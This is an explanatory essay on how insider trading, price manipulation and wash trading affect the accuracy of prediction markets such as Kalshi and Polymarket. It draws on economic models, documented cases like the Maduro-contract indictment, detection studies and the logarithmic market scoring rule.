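An insider's trade helps readers more the earlier it comes. An official who learns of a decision on Monday and bets that afternoon could give the public four days' warning of an announcement on Friday, while one who bets an hour before the announcement gives almost none. Most inside information also comes out eventually, whereas an outsider who studies bank failures may discover something that nobody was going to announce.

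### How a possible insider deters research

Outsiders may stop doing research if they expect to compete with insiders. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices* (1992) that insider trading can make share prices less accurate because fewer outsiders gather information and an insider with little competition trades less aggressively.

Kyle's model gives a rough idea of when this loss outweighs the gain. Suppose the contract's value has a standard deviation of 20 cents and uninformed orders have one of 5,000 contracts. A single informed trader then expects to make $500. If n traders have the same information, each expects to make

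σvσu / ((n + 1)√n),

and together they remove n/(n + 1) of the variance. With two traders, that comes to $236 each and two-thirds of the variance.

Suppose an insider is present half the time, and an outsider must decide whether to pay for the same information before knowing if the insider will be there. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone can see the number of informed traders once trading starts. The outsider expects to make $500 if the insider stays away and $236 otherwise, an average of $368. The table shows the average share of the variance that trading removes.

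| Cost of research | No insiders | Insider present half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 50% | 58% |
| $400 | 50% | 25% |
| $600 | 0% | 25% |

If the research costs $300, the outsider does it whether or not insiders can trade, and the insider improves the price further. If it costs $400, the research is worthwhile only if insiders can't trade. When they can, the outsider stays away, and half the time there is no insider to replace them. If it costs $600, nobody would have done the research anyway, so the insider's information only improves the price.

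Thin markets usually belong in the bottom row, because serious research costs more than an outsider could earn there, even with no competition. Fishman and Hagerty's objection is therefore stronger for medium-sized markets, where research is barely profitable.

Insiders may be the reason a market is thin. Market makers can't tell which of many similar markets contains an insider, so they protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices (the spread) in all of them. If an insider trades in one of ten markets on drug approvals, the price in that market may become more accurate, while trading becomes more expensive in the other nine. A wide spread also deters research, because outsiders can't profit from small discoveries.

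Market makers may leave altogether if they don't win enough from overconfident takers to cover their losses to insiders. Insiders then have nobody to trade with, so their knowledge doesn't reach the price. An insider can therefore make a thin market's price more accurate if makers don't expect insider trading, but if they do, they may withdraw all their orders.

### Officials who can change the outcome or give it away

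Some insiders can influence the event they bet on. An official could buy cheap contracts on an unlikely outcome and then bring it about. The bet would make the price more accurate, but the official's decision would be corrupt.

In April 2026, Kalshi disciplined three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. A candidate who bets on losing can improve the odds of winning the bet by campaigning less. A former White House teleprompter operator must pay $172,000 over bets on what Donald Trump would say in speeches, according to CBS News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets*. Anyone who sees a speech in advance can win such a bet, and anyone able to edit it could add the winning word.

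A thin market limits the temptation to influence the outcome because there is little to win. A council member with the deciding vote on the stadium could buy every YES contract in the thin order book for $392.50 and gain $357.50. That is a small reward for corrupting a vote, but it might be enough to persuade a speechwriter to change one word.

Bets can also give away secrets. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, thinks foreign intelligence agencies are probably watching Polymarket's military markets, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). When an insider's bet makes the forecast in these markets more accurate, it also gives an enemy better information.

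### Three bets on a press secretary

In October 2026, Kalshi's price implied about a 1% chance that Katie Zacharia, a conservative commentator, would become the next White House press secretary. *Probe launched into trades tied to Katie Zacharia selection* (The News International, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes three bets on her shortly before news of her selection emerged.

| When | Stake | Payout |
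|---|---|---|
| Late Thursday | $19 | $1,896 |
| Friday | about $74 | $3,689 |
| Friday | about $80 | $4,023 |

*Kalshi Investigates Three Bets That Stood to Turn $173 Into $9,600* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the bettors paid 1 or 2 cents per contract. Kalshi opened an investigation, but that doesn't prove the bettors had inside information. Some people regularly buy long shots, so whenever one comes in, somebody will have bet on it.

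Even if all three bettors knew about the selection, the public could learn almost nothing from the price. A reader who checked it just before the news would still have seen a chance of about 1%. A rise from 1 cent to 2 closes only 1 cent of the 99-cent gap between the starting price and the $1 payout.

The bets were too small to raise the price further. Someone certain of the outcome could have kept buying at 10 or even 50 cents and still made a profit. The bettors may have feared detection, had little money, found few contracts on offer or heard only a rumour.

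Other traders also had no reason to react. The median trade in Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data was $35, so bets of $19 and $80 looked ordinary. Kalshi, unlike Polymarket, doesn't show the public which account placed an order. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a purchase should raise an observer's estimate more when the buyer is more likely to be an insider. If 5% of the people who place a certain kind of order are insiders and the rest buy or sell at random, a purchase should raise the estimate from 10% to only 11%. If half are insiders, the estimate should rise to 25%.

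Polymarket's public records make unusual bets easier to recognise. According to Inkl, Szakonyi told reporters that big traders and bots often copy these bets. Copying can move the price much further than the insider's own money would, so an insider who wants to buy at a low price has a reason to avoid being copied by splitting the order between accounts or waiting until the last moment.

A secret is harder to conceal when many people know it. In Kyle's model, ten insiders with the same information would remove 91% of the variance, compared with 50% for one. That helps explain why the rumour about Jeff Bezos and the Super Bowl moved the price so quickly.

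Large bets can also come too late to inform people who follow the market price. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that in the hours before the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026, six new Polymarket wallets bought YES at prices as low as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. The records don't establish that the wallets' owners had inside information. Even if they did, the public had little more than an hour to benefit from that wallet's bets.

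### The soldier and the Maduro contracts

Prosecutors have made a much more specific accusation against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier. In the Justice Department's April 2026 announcement of the indictment, *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, they allege that he helped plan and carry out the January 3 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

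According to the release, Van Dyke had access to classified information about the operation from around December 8, 2025. He opened a Polymarket account on December 26 and began betting the next day. He made about 13 bets, all on YES, on contracts such as one on whether Maduro would be out of power by January 31. Prosecutors say he bet a total of $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881. They also say he withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and asked Polymarket to delete his account three days later.

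The CFTC also filed a civil complaint and is seeking restitution and financial penalties, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges U.S. Service Member With Insider Trading* (2026). The agency alleges that Van Dyke bought more than 436,000 contracts on Maduro's removal by the end of January and made over $404,000 on them, Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports. These figures imply that he paid about $32,000, or roughly 7 cents per contract.

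If the allegations are true, Van Dyke helped plan the operation and bet tens of thousands of dollars on it while the price implied a chance of about 7%. He couldn't have been certain of success, since military operations can fail or be called off, but he probably believed the chance was far higher than that. The bets were hundreds of times larger than those on the press secretary, yet they gave readers little warning. If the price had risen to 60 cents, readers would have had a better forecast, but Maduro's guards could have seen it too.

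Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to open on Monday, December 7, 2026 (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026), and jury selection took place in Manhattan that day (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026). His lawyers haven't conceded that he made the trades, and they say the relevant information was already public. If it was, whoever made the bets could have been an informed trader without being an insider, and the low price was a poor forecast that anyone could have corrected.

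### Searching trading records for insiders

Courts can examine what one defendant knew, but researchers usually have only trading records. Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market separately, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score combines five signals:

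- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet on one side

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 combinations, which won 69.9% of the time. They calculated that this win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and they estimate that the flagged bets made about $143 million in anomalous profit.

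The win rate is hard to interpret because profitability is one of the screen's signals. Suppose 1,000 people bet on coin tosses and 500 win. A screen that flags 60% of the winners and 26% of the losers will select 430 people, of whom about 70% won, although none of them knew anything in advance. A comparison with chance accounts for this only if the researchers also apply the screen to the randomised results. Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *ForesightFlow* that the screen also can't identify insiders while a market is open, because nobody yet knows who will profit.

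Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that a suspicious bet may be a hedge or part of a larger strategy, and that some patterns may be coincidences. Skilled traders can also make large, well-timed and profitable bets. The flagged wallets average more than four flagged combinations each, with an average profit of about $680 per combination, which looks more like many people trading regularly than a few people exploiting a secret. Nearly a third of the flagged bets lost, which should be rare for people who know the outcome.

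Mitts and Ofir call $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound" because their screen leaves out sales, positions under $500 and insiders who keep their bets small to avoid detection. But the estimate may also include profits made by skilled or lucky traders, so the true figure for insiders could be larger or smaller. The $500 minimum is a particular problem in thin markets. All three bets on the press secretary would have fallen below it, even if they had been placed on Polymarket.

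Gómez-Cram and colleagues used narrower criteria to flag 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders. According to Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, they looked for recently opened accounts that traded heavily and profitably on a single event and then became inactive. Their separate test for skilled traders can't identify these accounts because it requires a longer trading record.

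Their method flagged three accounts in the Maduro markets, and the profit of the most successful one matched the figure in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. This is encouraging, but Nechepurenko notes that nobody has measured how many of the 1,950 flagged accounts really belonged to insiders. Someone who opens an account, wins one big bet by luck and never returns would look the same as an insider. Mitts and Ofir flagged over a hundred times as many combinations as Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged accounts. The periods and units differ, but the gap still suggests that the number of suspected insiders depends heavily on the definition.

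The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that 52% of long-shot bets in Polymarket's military markets won. Long shots should lose most of the time, so a win rate this high is suspicious. It is less suspicious if many of the winning bets were on the same few events, because one surprise attack can make hundreds of long shots win together.

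### Contracts with a deadline

Most documented cases of suspected insider trading involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date. Nechepurenko puts the share at 87.5%, based on an inventory of eight episodes covering 32 markets. Such contracts suit insiders who know when something will happen. Even if everyone expects a war eventually, a contract on war by Friday will be cheap, and an officer who knows the war will start by then can profit by buying it.

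But the sample is small, and reporters are more likely to notice long shots that suddenly win. The figure would also mean little if most contracts on wars and government decisions have deadlines anyway. The documented cases in *ForesightFlow* don't cluster in the busiest markets, with trading volumes ranging from $148,000 to $2.57 billion. This inventory can't show how common insiders are in the smallest markets. Nechepurenko found that the data source for the wider study returned no trade history for markets with less than about $50,000 in volume.

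Deadlines also make an insider's influence harder to see. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each day. A contract that pays $1 if it happens within 30 days is worth 26 cents at first. If nothing has happened after 20 days, the contract is worth 10 cents. If insiders' buying holds the price at 15 cents, they have raised it by half, but a reader sees only a fall from 26 cents to 15.

Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* tries to measure how much information reaches the price before the public learns of an event. Its Information Leakage Score is

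(price just before the news − opening price) / (settlement value − opening price).

A score of 1 means the price had moved all the way to its final value before the news, and a score of 0 means it hadn't moved. A rise from 1 cent to 2 before Zacharia's selection would score about 0.01, although Nechepurenko doesn't recommend the measure for contracts that start below 10 cents or above 90.

*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applies the score to a contract on whether American forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. The contract opened at 25 cents and stood at 33.5 cents just before a special forces operation there on April 3, which gives a score of 0.11. But first-day trades averaged 46 cents. Using that average as the starting price would make the score −0.23, so this case is poor evidence of a leak.

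The price then fell below 1 cent because traders didn't think the operation met the contract's conditions, but on April 9 the contract settled YES. Even a trader who had known about the operation in advance would have had to guess how the contract would settle. So the price can fail to reflect an insider's knowledge of an event, even in a market with $269 million of volume.

In the wider study, Nechepurenko could compute scores for only 88 of 12,708 markets, and only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news changed slightly.

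### What the law prohibits

American law allows some trading on private information. The CFTC applies section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and its own Rule 180.1 to people who misuse such information in futures and swaps markets. Brattle's *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (2026) notes some uncertainty about how these rules apply to event contracts. Mitts and Ofir explain that trading on lawfully obtained commercial information is legal if there is no fraud or deception. A farmer can trade grain futures knowing how the harvest went, but an employee who promised to keep information confidential may not be free to trade on it.

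Government employees also face a restriction called the Eddie Murphy rule, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform. Investment Executive reports that the CFTC used it for the first time against Van Dyke.

Much of the CFTC's power over an event contract depends on whether the contract is a swap, a kind of derivative that the agency regulates. Prosecutors in Van Dyke's case say that the contracts on Maduro are swaps because they "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). Judge Margaret Garnett left the question for the trial, and the answer could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr. Another federal judge in Manhattan ruled in November 2026 that the sports contracts on a platform called Novig are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*).

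Other laws have gaps too. Mitts and Ofir argue that wire fraud charges require the stolen information to have commercial value to its owner, which is doubtful for military plans or news of a friend's engagement. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7004, would ban federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on inside information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that the bill would have stopped the cases they describe, which may have involved soldiers, foreigners, corporate employees and people with private social knowledge.

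The exchanges also police their own traders. Kalshi must monitor its markets because the CFTC supervises it. Polymarket's international platform has no such obligation, although the company says it reported Van Dyke's trading to the authorities. Mitts and Ofir worry that this difference encourages insiders to use Polymarket. Insiders there face fewer legal constraints but leave a public record of their trades, which other traders can copy and researchers can search.

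### What enforcement does to accuracy

Enforcement should narrow spreads if it keeps insiders away. In the even-odds version of Glosten and Milgrom's model, halving the share of informed takers halves the spread. Research then becomes more profitable, and makers can afford to offer more contracts.

But enforcement is most likely to deter large bets from new accounts, which are the easiest to detect and reveal the most to other traders. An insider who fears prosecution may bet $80 instead of $80,000. Market makers then lose less, but the price moves less too, so partial enforcement can remove most of the information insiders supply even if they keep trading.

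The effect on accuracy should therefore depend on whether outsiders can study the question. Analysts can study a company's sales, so keeping its employees out may attract enough research to replace the information they would have supplied. When one person chooses a press secretary in private, outsiders have much less to study, and banning insiders mainly removes what insiders know. Judging by the October bets, that loss could be small, since Zacharia's price was still about 1 cent just before the news.

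## Deliberate price pushing and fake volume

Insiders and researchers trade to make money, and when they are right, their trades move the price closer to the outcome. Other traders care more about the price itself than about profit. A campaign that looks likely to win may find it easier to raise money and keep its volunteers, so a rich supporter might think it worthwhile to overpay for its contracts.

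Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a price can influence donors, journalists and party officials even when it contains no information, because each of them knows the others have seen it. He adds that thin markets can produce large, uninformative price moves by accident. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can also cause one deliberately.

### How a manipulator can make a price more accurate

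Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators may improve forecasts. A manipulator's orders depend on the price the manipulator wants, not on evidence about the event. To other traders, a manipulator is therefore another uninformed trader, who on average loses money to people who know more.

Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator to a version of Kyle's model, and the quiet market described earlier roughly illustrates the result. Uninformed orders there had a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, so an informed trader could expect to make only $100, and nobody would pay $500 for research. Suppose a manipulator joins, and nobody can tell whether this person wants a high or low price. If the manipulator's orders have a standard deviation of 5,000 contracts, the informed trader's expected profit rises to about $510, about $490 of it from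 the manipulator's losses. The research is now just worth doing, and the typical price error falls from 20 cents to 14.

The improvement depends on other traders being unsure what the manipulator wants. If everyone knew that the manipulator would buy exactly 5,000 contracts, market makers would subtract those contracts from the total order. The price would be the same as without the manipulator, and a trader would still earn only $100 from research.

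The argument also assumes that traders expect manipulation. If they don't, market makers will mistake a manipulator's purchases for an informed trader's and raise the price, by 10 cents for every 1,000 contracts bought in the quiet market. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* makes the same assumption when it predicts that accuracy will improve as more rich interests "are known to want to manipulate" prices.

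### What a correction needs

A manipulator's losses lead to a correction only if other traders meet four conditions:

- **They know roughly what the price should be.** In a thin market, perhaps nobody has studied the question, and traders may take the manipulator's purchases for news.
- **They have enough money on the exchange.** This is rarely a problem in a thin market, where small sums move the price back as easily as they moved it away.
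- **They notice in time.** Few people watch a thin market, and a manipulator may need the price to hold only until a journalist has quoted it.
- **They can trade cheaply enough to profit.** Thin markets often fail here, because spreads are wide and there is little to win.

In the thin stadium market, a manipulator could buy 500 YES contracts for $247.50 and raise the last trade price to 58 cents. If the true chance is 41%, the expected loss is $42.50. That money goes to traders whose sell offers were already in the order book, not to anyone who notices the manipulation afterwards. A trader who notices can sell immediately only to the old bid at 38 cents, which is less than the 41 cents a contract is worth on that assumption. Offering contracts at 50 cents would make the price look more sensible but would earn nothing unless somebody bought them.

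A manipulator who wants to hold the price up has to keep paying. If the manipulator bids 55 cents for 200 contracts, other traders can sell at that price and expect to make 14 cents each, or $28 in total. That may be too little for anyone to bother checking the council's agenda. In the deep stadium market, buying every contract offered at 45 cents or less would cost $78,800, with an expected loss of $5,000.

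Most political markets are closer to the thin example. The essay *Building the truth machine* used data from Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate the cost of moving each political market's price by 5 cents. It judged that only 1.3% of them were so expensive to move that news outlets could report their prices. The estimates come from visible orders, so they miss traders who would step in after a price moved.

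### Bets at the racetrack and on Manifold

To measure a manipulator's effect, researchers need to know what the price would have been without the manipulation. The economist Colin Camerer solved this problem in 1998 by betting $500 or $1,000 on randomly chosen horses and comparing those horses with similar ones in the same races. The racetracks pooled all bets and divided the pool among the winners, so a large bet visibly shortened a horse's odds. Camerer cancelled his bets before each race. Other bettors' reactions roughly offset one another, and the effect of his bets disappeared within about 20 minutes.

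Cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, so this experiment tested only whether other people would follow it. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) left their bets in place. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money that could at the time be converted into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or did nothing. Each price change cost at most $2 at the rate for converting play money into donations.

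The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the two groups' average prices. It was still 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. After 60 days, it was 5.9 points in the markets that hadn't yet settled. The table shows how much of the gap had closed after a week in different kinds of market.

| Markets compared | Less active or no outside forecast | More active or with an outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
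| Number of traders, below or above the median | 17% | 33% |
| Total volume, below or above the median | 19% | 31% |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 19% | 51% |
| Same question on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 23% | 47% |

Recent trading made more difference than total volume, which suggests that an old market with few current traders offers little protection. However, only the result for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These characteristics also weren't randomly assigned, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

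A push can last even if nobody mistakes it for news, because the manipulator still holds the contracts and the price reflects one more trader's stake. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, eleven equally rich traders had beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After a manipulator pushed the price from 50% to 55%, trading reversed only about 40% of the change. Trading reversed more of the change when there were more traders, and none of it when traders adopted the current price as their belief.

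Correcting a $2 push earns almost nothing, so the Manifold result could overstate how well manipulation works when more money is at stake. The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, with pushes of 4 points that cost $15.72 on average. The gap narrowed but remained six days later. Manifold makes correction easier in one respect, because a program is always ready to trade at the new price, while a trader correcting a price in a thin order book may have to wait for someone to accept an offer.

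### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. They paid some traders extra if the price was high, but prices were just as accurate as without these incentives. The other traders knew that manipulators were present and changed the prices at which they were willing to trade.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who saw only the prices and had to forecast what the assets were worth. Some traders had an incentive to mislead the observers and did try to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

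Manipulators with more money have done more damage. Deck, Lin and Porter reported in 2013 that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could ruin a laboratory market's prices and mislead people who relied on them. This fits the theory, since other traders can't correct a price if they run out of money first. In nearly all these experiments, researchers also give traders useful information and pay them to watch the price for an hour, whereas informed, attentive traders are what thin markets most often lack.

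An attempt to manipulate a price can do harm even if it fails. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked participants to act as managers who could base decisions on a market's price. When the market had manipulators, managers made too little use of the information in the price. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the market. So the awareness of manipulation that helps traders correct a price may also stop readers from using it.

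### The Romney trader

*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses records of every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 American presidential election. One of the market's 6,300 accounts placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks, and about a quarter over the whole campaign. The account lost $6.9 million when Barack Obama won.

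On the afternoon of election day, the order book contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of their $10 payout, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Most traders would avoid leaving such large orders open while results were arriving, because better-informed people could trade against them. Rothschild and Sethi traced the orders to the same account.

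Intrade's prices barely moved for hours, while Obama's price rose on the British exchange Betfair. Between 7:30 and about 9 p.m., the trader spent over $375,000 to hold the price on Intrade. When the trader withdrew, Obama's price there quickly rose to match Betfair's.

Other traders could see the correct price on Betfair and had a strong incentive to bet against this account, but they didn't have enough money on Intrade. At 7:30 p.m., buying the Obama contracts on offer at around 70% would have taken over $100,000, and traders couldn't transfer funds to the exchange at short notice. Those who bet against the manipulator did profit from its losses, as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts, but the correction came hours late.

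This market was busy and had a narrow spread, but one person supplied much of the ample depth available to anyone selling Romney contracts. A price that hardly moves when people trade may reflect broad agreement or a single trader trying to keep it there.

Rothschild and Sethi can't prove what the trader wanted. Someone who simply believed Romney would win could have bought his contracts more cheaply on Betfair, though Americans would have found that difficult. The trader could also have been hedging a bet that share prices would fall, in case a Romney victory made them rise, but shares had not been following the election odds in the usual way. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that the trader was trying to help Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout. They doubt that it worked, because people noticed the odd prices and could compare them with prices on other exchanges.

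### The French trader

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Polymarket traced $45 million in bets on Donald Trump to a French citizen, and that the bets temporarily raised Trump's price. Many commentators suspected the trader of trying to make Trump look stronger than he was. The trader, who called himself Théo, told The Wall Street Journal that he had no political aim and only wanted to make money. He said he had paid for private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and that the results had convinced him the public polls were wrong.

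If that is true, Théo was the kind of informed trader that prediction markets need. Trump's victory made him a very large profit but doesn't prove he was informed, since a manipulator can also be lucky. The way someone trades is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal's *Political Exchange* (2008) points out that honest traders try not to move the price, because that makes their own purchases more expensive, while a manipulator wants to move it as far as possible. The article describes large purchases of John McCain's contracts on Intrade at quiet times as suspected manipulation. One burst of buying at about 8 a.m. raised his price from 47 to 51.

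Théo said he had split his bets into small purchases across several accounts to avoid driving up the price, as a trader seeking profit would. But this can also give readers the false impression that several people independently favour Trump. Nechepurenko proposes a credibility index that gives a price move a higher score when most orders are on one side and many accounts take part, but one person with enough accounts could meet both conditions.

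### How long a distortion lasts

Smart and colleagues built a computer simulation of an election market to find out when a rich trader's influence persists. Each simulated bettor starts with between $100 and $1,000. In every round, the bettors receive an imprecise reading of public opinion, revise their estimates and place orders. The price then moves towards the side with more demand. The researchers then added a much richer bettor whose estimate is wrong.

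Like Farah in the three-trader example, this bettor shifts the price in proportion to their share of the market's money times the size of their error. How long the shift lasts depends on how quickly the others learn. In the simulation, bettors carry over part of their old estimate into each round. If they carry over 30%, the average in the model, 9% of an initial error remains after two rounds. If they carry over 90%, the error takes about seven rounds to halve. Distortions also last longer when bettors copy the price, because the rich bettor's purchases then change what everyone else believes.

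The rounds don't correspond to hours or days, so the simulation doesn't show how long a real distortion would last. In the simulation, every bettor also receives free evidence in every round, and there is no spread. Thin markets often lack both advantages, so corrections there are likely to be slower.

### Contracts whose outcome a trader can change

Manipulators who overpay for a contract normally lose money on average once it settles, but traders who can change the outcome can avoid that loss. Some contracts make this possible for people with no inside position. For example, Polymarket offers contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over the next 15 minutes, and anyone can try to move that price by trading Bitcoin.

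Suppose a contract pays $1 if a little-known cryptocurrency trades above $2.00 at 3:15 p.m. Shortly before then, the currency trades at $1.99 and YES costs 30 cents. A trader buys 20,000 YES contracts for $6,000, then buys enough of the currency to push it above $2.00 at 3:15. The contracts pay $20,000, so if the trader loses $1,500 reselling the currency, the profit is still $12,500. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Dai and colleagues showing that short-duration contracts like this can transfer money from uninformed traders to manipulators.

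A thin prediction market is safer in this case. In one as thin as the stadium market, the trader could gain only a few hundred dollars, less than it would cost to move the currency. The risk is greatest when the contract is easy to buy in large amounts but the asset it depends on is thinly traded.

Such manipulation may not show up in accuracy scores. The manipulator's buying raises the contract's price, and the contract then pays $1, so the market appears to have forecast well.

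### Wash trading

People can also fake volume through wash trading, in which a person or group buys and sells without taking a net position, usually to make a market look busier. One person can do it with two accounts, or several people can pass contracts among themselves. Wash trading is illegal in the United States. Yash Kanoria, a co-author of a Columbia University study of the practice, told Fortune (2025) that it "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market".

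*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of accounts that trade mostly with each other and rarely with anyone else. The 2025 version estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's all-time volume fitted this pattern. The share began to rise in July 2024 and reached nearly 60% that December. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found a median share of only about 1% per market.

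| | Sirolly and colleagues | Dubach |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as suspicious | Groups of accounts that trade mostly with each other | An account that trades with itself, or two accounts that trade and then swap sides within about four minutes |
| Period | About three years, to 2025 | Four weeks in February and March 2026 |
| Markets | The whole exchange | 600 markets, 58% of them on cryptocurrency |
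| Result | About 25% of all volume | Median of 0.97% per market, maximum of 22.2% |

Dubach calls his figure a lower bound because his rule catches only the simplest cases. If Ana sells 500 contracts to Ben, Ben sells them to Carla and Carla sells them back to Ana, the rule misses the ring because no two accounts have traded with each other in both directions. The network method can find it, but may flag honest accounts, since automated market makers sometimes trade in similar patterns. The Columbia researchers describe their figures as estimates.

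The median share of fake volume per market can also differ greatly from the fake share of total volume. Suppose 99 markets each have $10,000 of volume, 1% of it fake, and one market has $1 million, half of it fake. The median is 1%, but about 26% of all the volume is fake.

Wash trading also varies by type of market. The Columbia study put it at 45% of volume in sports markets but only 3% in cryptocurrency markets, according to BingX's *Columbia Study Identifies Nearly 25% of Polymarket Volume as Wash Trading*. Most of Dubach's markets were on cryptocurrency, so even the network method might have found little wash trading in a typical one. He also studied a later period, when it may have been less common. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither gives a reliable figure for the thinnest markets, and Dubach left out those with fewer than 100 trades.

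Wash trading can distort the price as well as the volume. Suppose market makers have withdrawn, leaving only a bid at 5 cents and an offer at 95. Someone with two accounts can offer 1,000 contracts at 80 cents from one and immediately buy them with the other. The last trade price is now 80 cents and the volume has risen by 1,000, but the person's overall position is unchanged and they have paid only fees. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on manipulators losing money to better-informed traders. Here the manipulator loses nothing to other traders, so nobody can profit by correcting the price.

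## Getting forecasts from a few traders by subsidising the market

In Kyle's model, research pays only if uninformed traders lose enough money to cover its cost. Few people bet for fun on a carmaker's weekly sales or a regulator's next ruling, so anyone who wants forecasts on such questions may have to lose money to informed traders themselves. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed a way for a sponsor to do this while knowing the maximum loss in advance.

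Hanson considers an extreme case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody will bet against this person, so an ordinary market can't extract the information. But a sponsor could pay the person for a forecast, using a formula that rewards honesty. One such formula, the logarithmic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum plus b × ln r, where r is the probability the person gave to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the stakes.

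If the sponsor asks several people, they will usually disagree, and there is no generally accepted way to combine their answers. Hanson's solution is to have them share one forecast. Anyone can change it at any time and collect the payment for the new forecast, as long as they cover the payment due to the previous forecaster. Each person's profit or loss is therefore

b × ln(new probability / old probability),

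using the probabilities of the outcome that happens. The sponsor pays only the last person.

### How the program sets prices

To a trader, this arrangement looks like a market in which a computer program is the market maker. If the program has sold y YES contracts and n NO contracts, its price for the next tiny fraction of a YES contract is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The price rises as people buy YES. Adding up the prices along the way gives the cost of a whole order, which is the increase in the cost function

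C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

Suppose a sponsor opens a market on the stadium vote with b = 100. The program has sold nothing, so the price is 50 cents. Ines thinks the chance is 80%. To raise the price to 80 cents, she buys 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 YES contracts. C rises from 100 × ln 2 to 100 × ln 5, so she pays $91.63, or about 66 cents per contract. If she is right about the 80%, her expected payout is $110.90, a gain of about $19.

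She stops buying at 80 cents because each extra contract costs less than she thinks it is worth below that price and more above it. Kyle's informed trader stops halfway because each extra contract raises the price of the whole order, whereas the program charges for each contract separately.

Jonas then decides that the chance is only 70%. He spends $13.35 on 53.9 NO contracts, which brings the YES price down to 70 cents.

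| | Council approves | Council refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ines (50¢ to 80¢) | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Jonas (80¢ to 70¢) | −$13.35 | +$40.55 |
| Sponsor | −$33.65 | +$51.08 |

The sponsor's result depends only on the starting and final prices, however many people trade in between. The sponsor loses the most, 100 × ln 2 = $69.31, when traders push the correct outcome's price almost to its maximum. With N outcomes that start at equal prices, the maximum loss is b × ln N.

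This limit lets the program keep trading when a human market maker would leave. Insiders can win at most $69.31 from this market's sponsor, and if they do, the sponsor gets an accurate forecast for the money. The subsidy also removes the obstacle that Milgrom and Stokey identified, because traders no longer have to profit at each other's expense.

A sponsor who already has an opinion can start the market at a different price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the sponsor's expected loss is then at most b times the entropy of the starting prices, a measure of the uncertainty they imply. With b = 100 and a starting price of 90 cents, the expected loss is at most $32.51 if the true probability is 90%. But if the council refuses and traders predict the refusal, the sponsor can lose up to $230.

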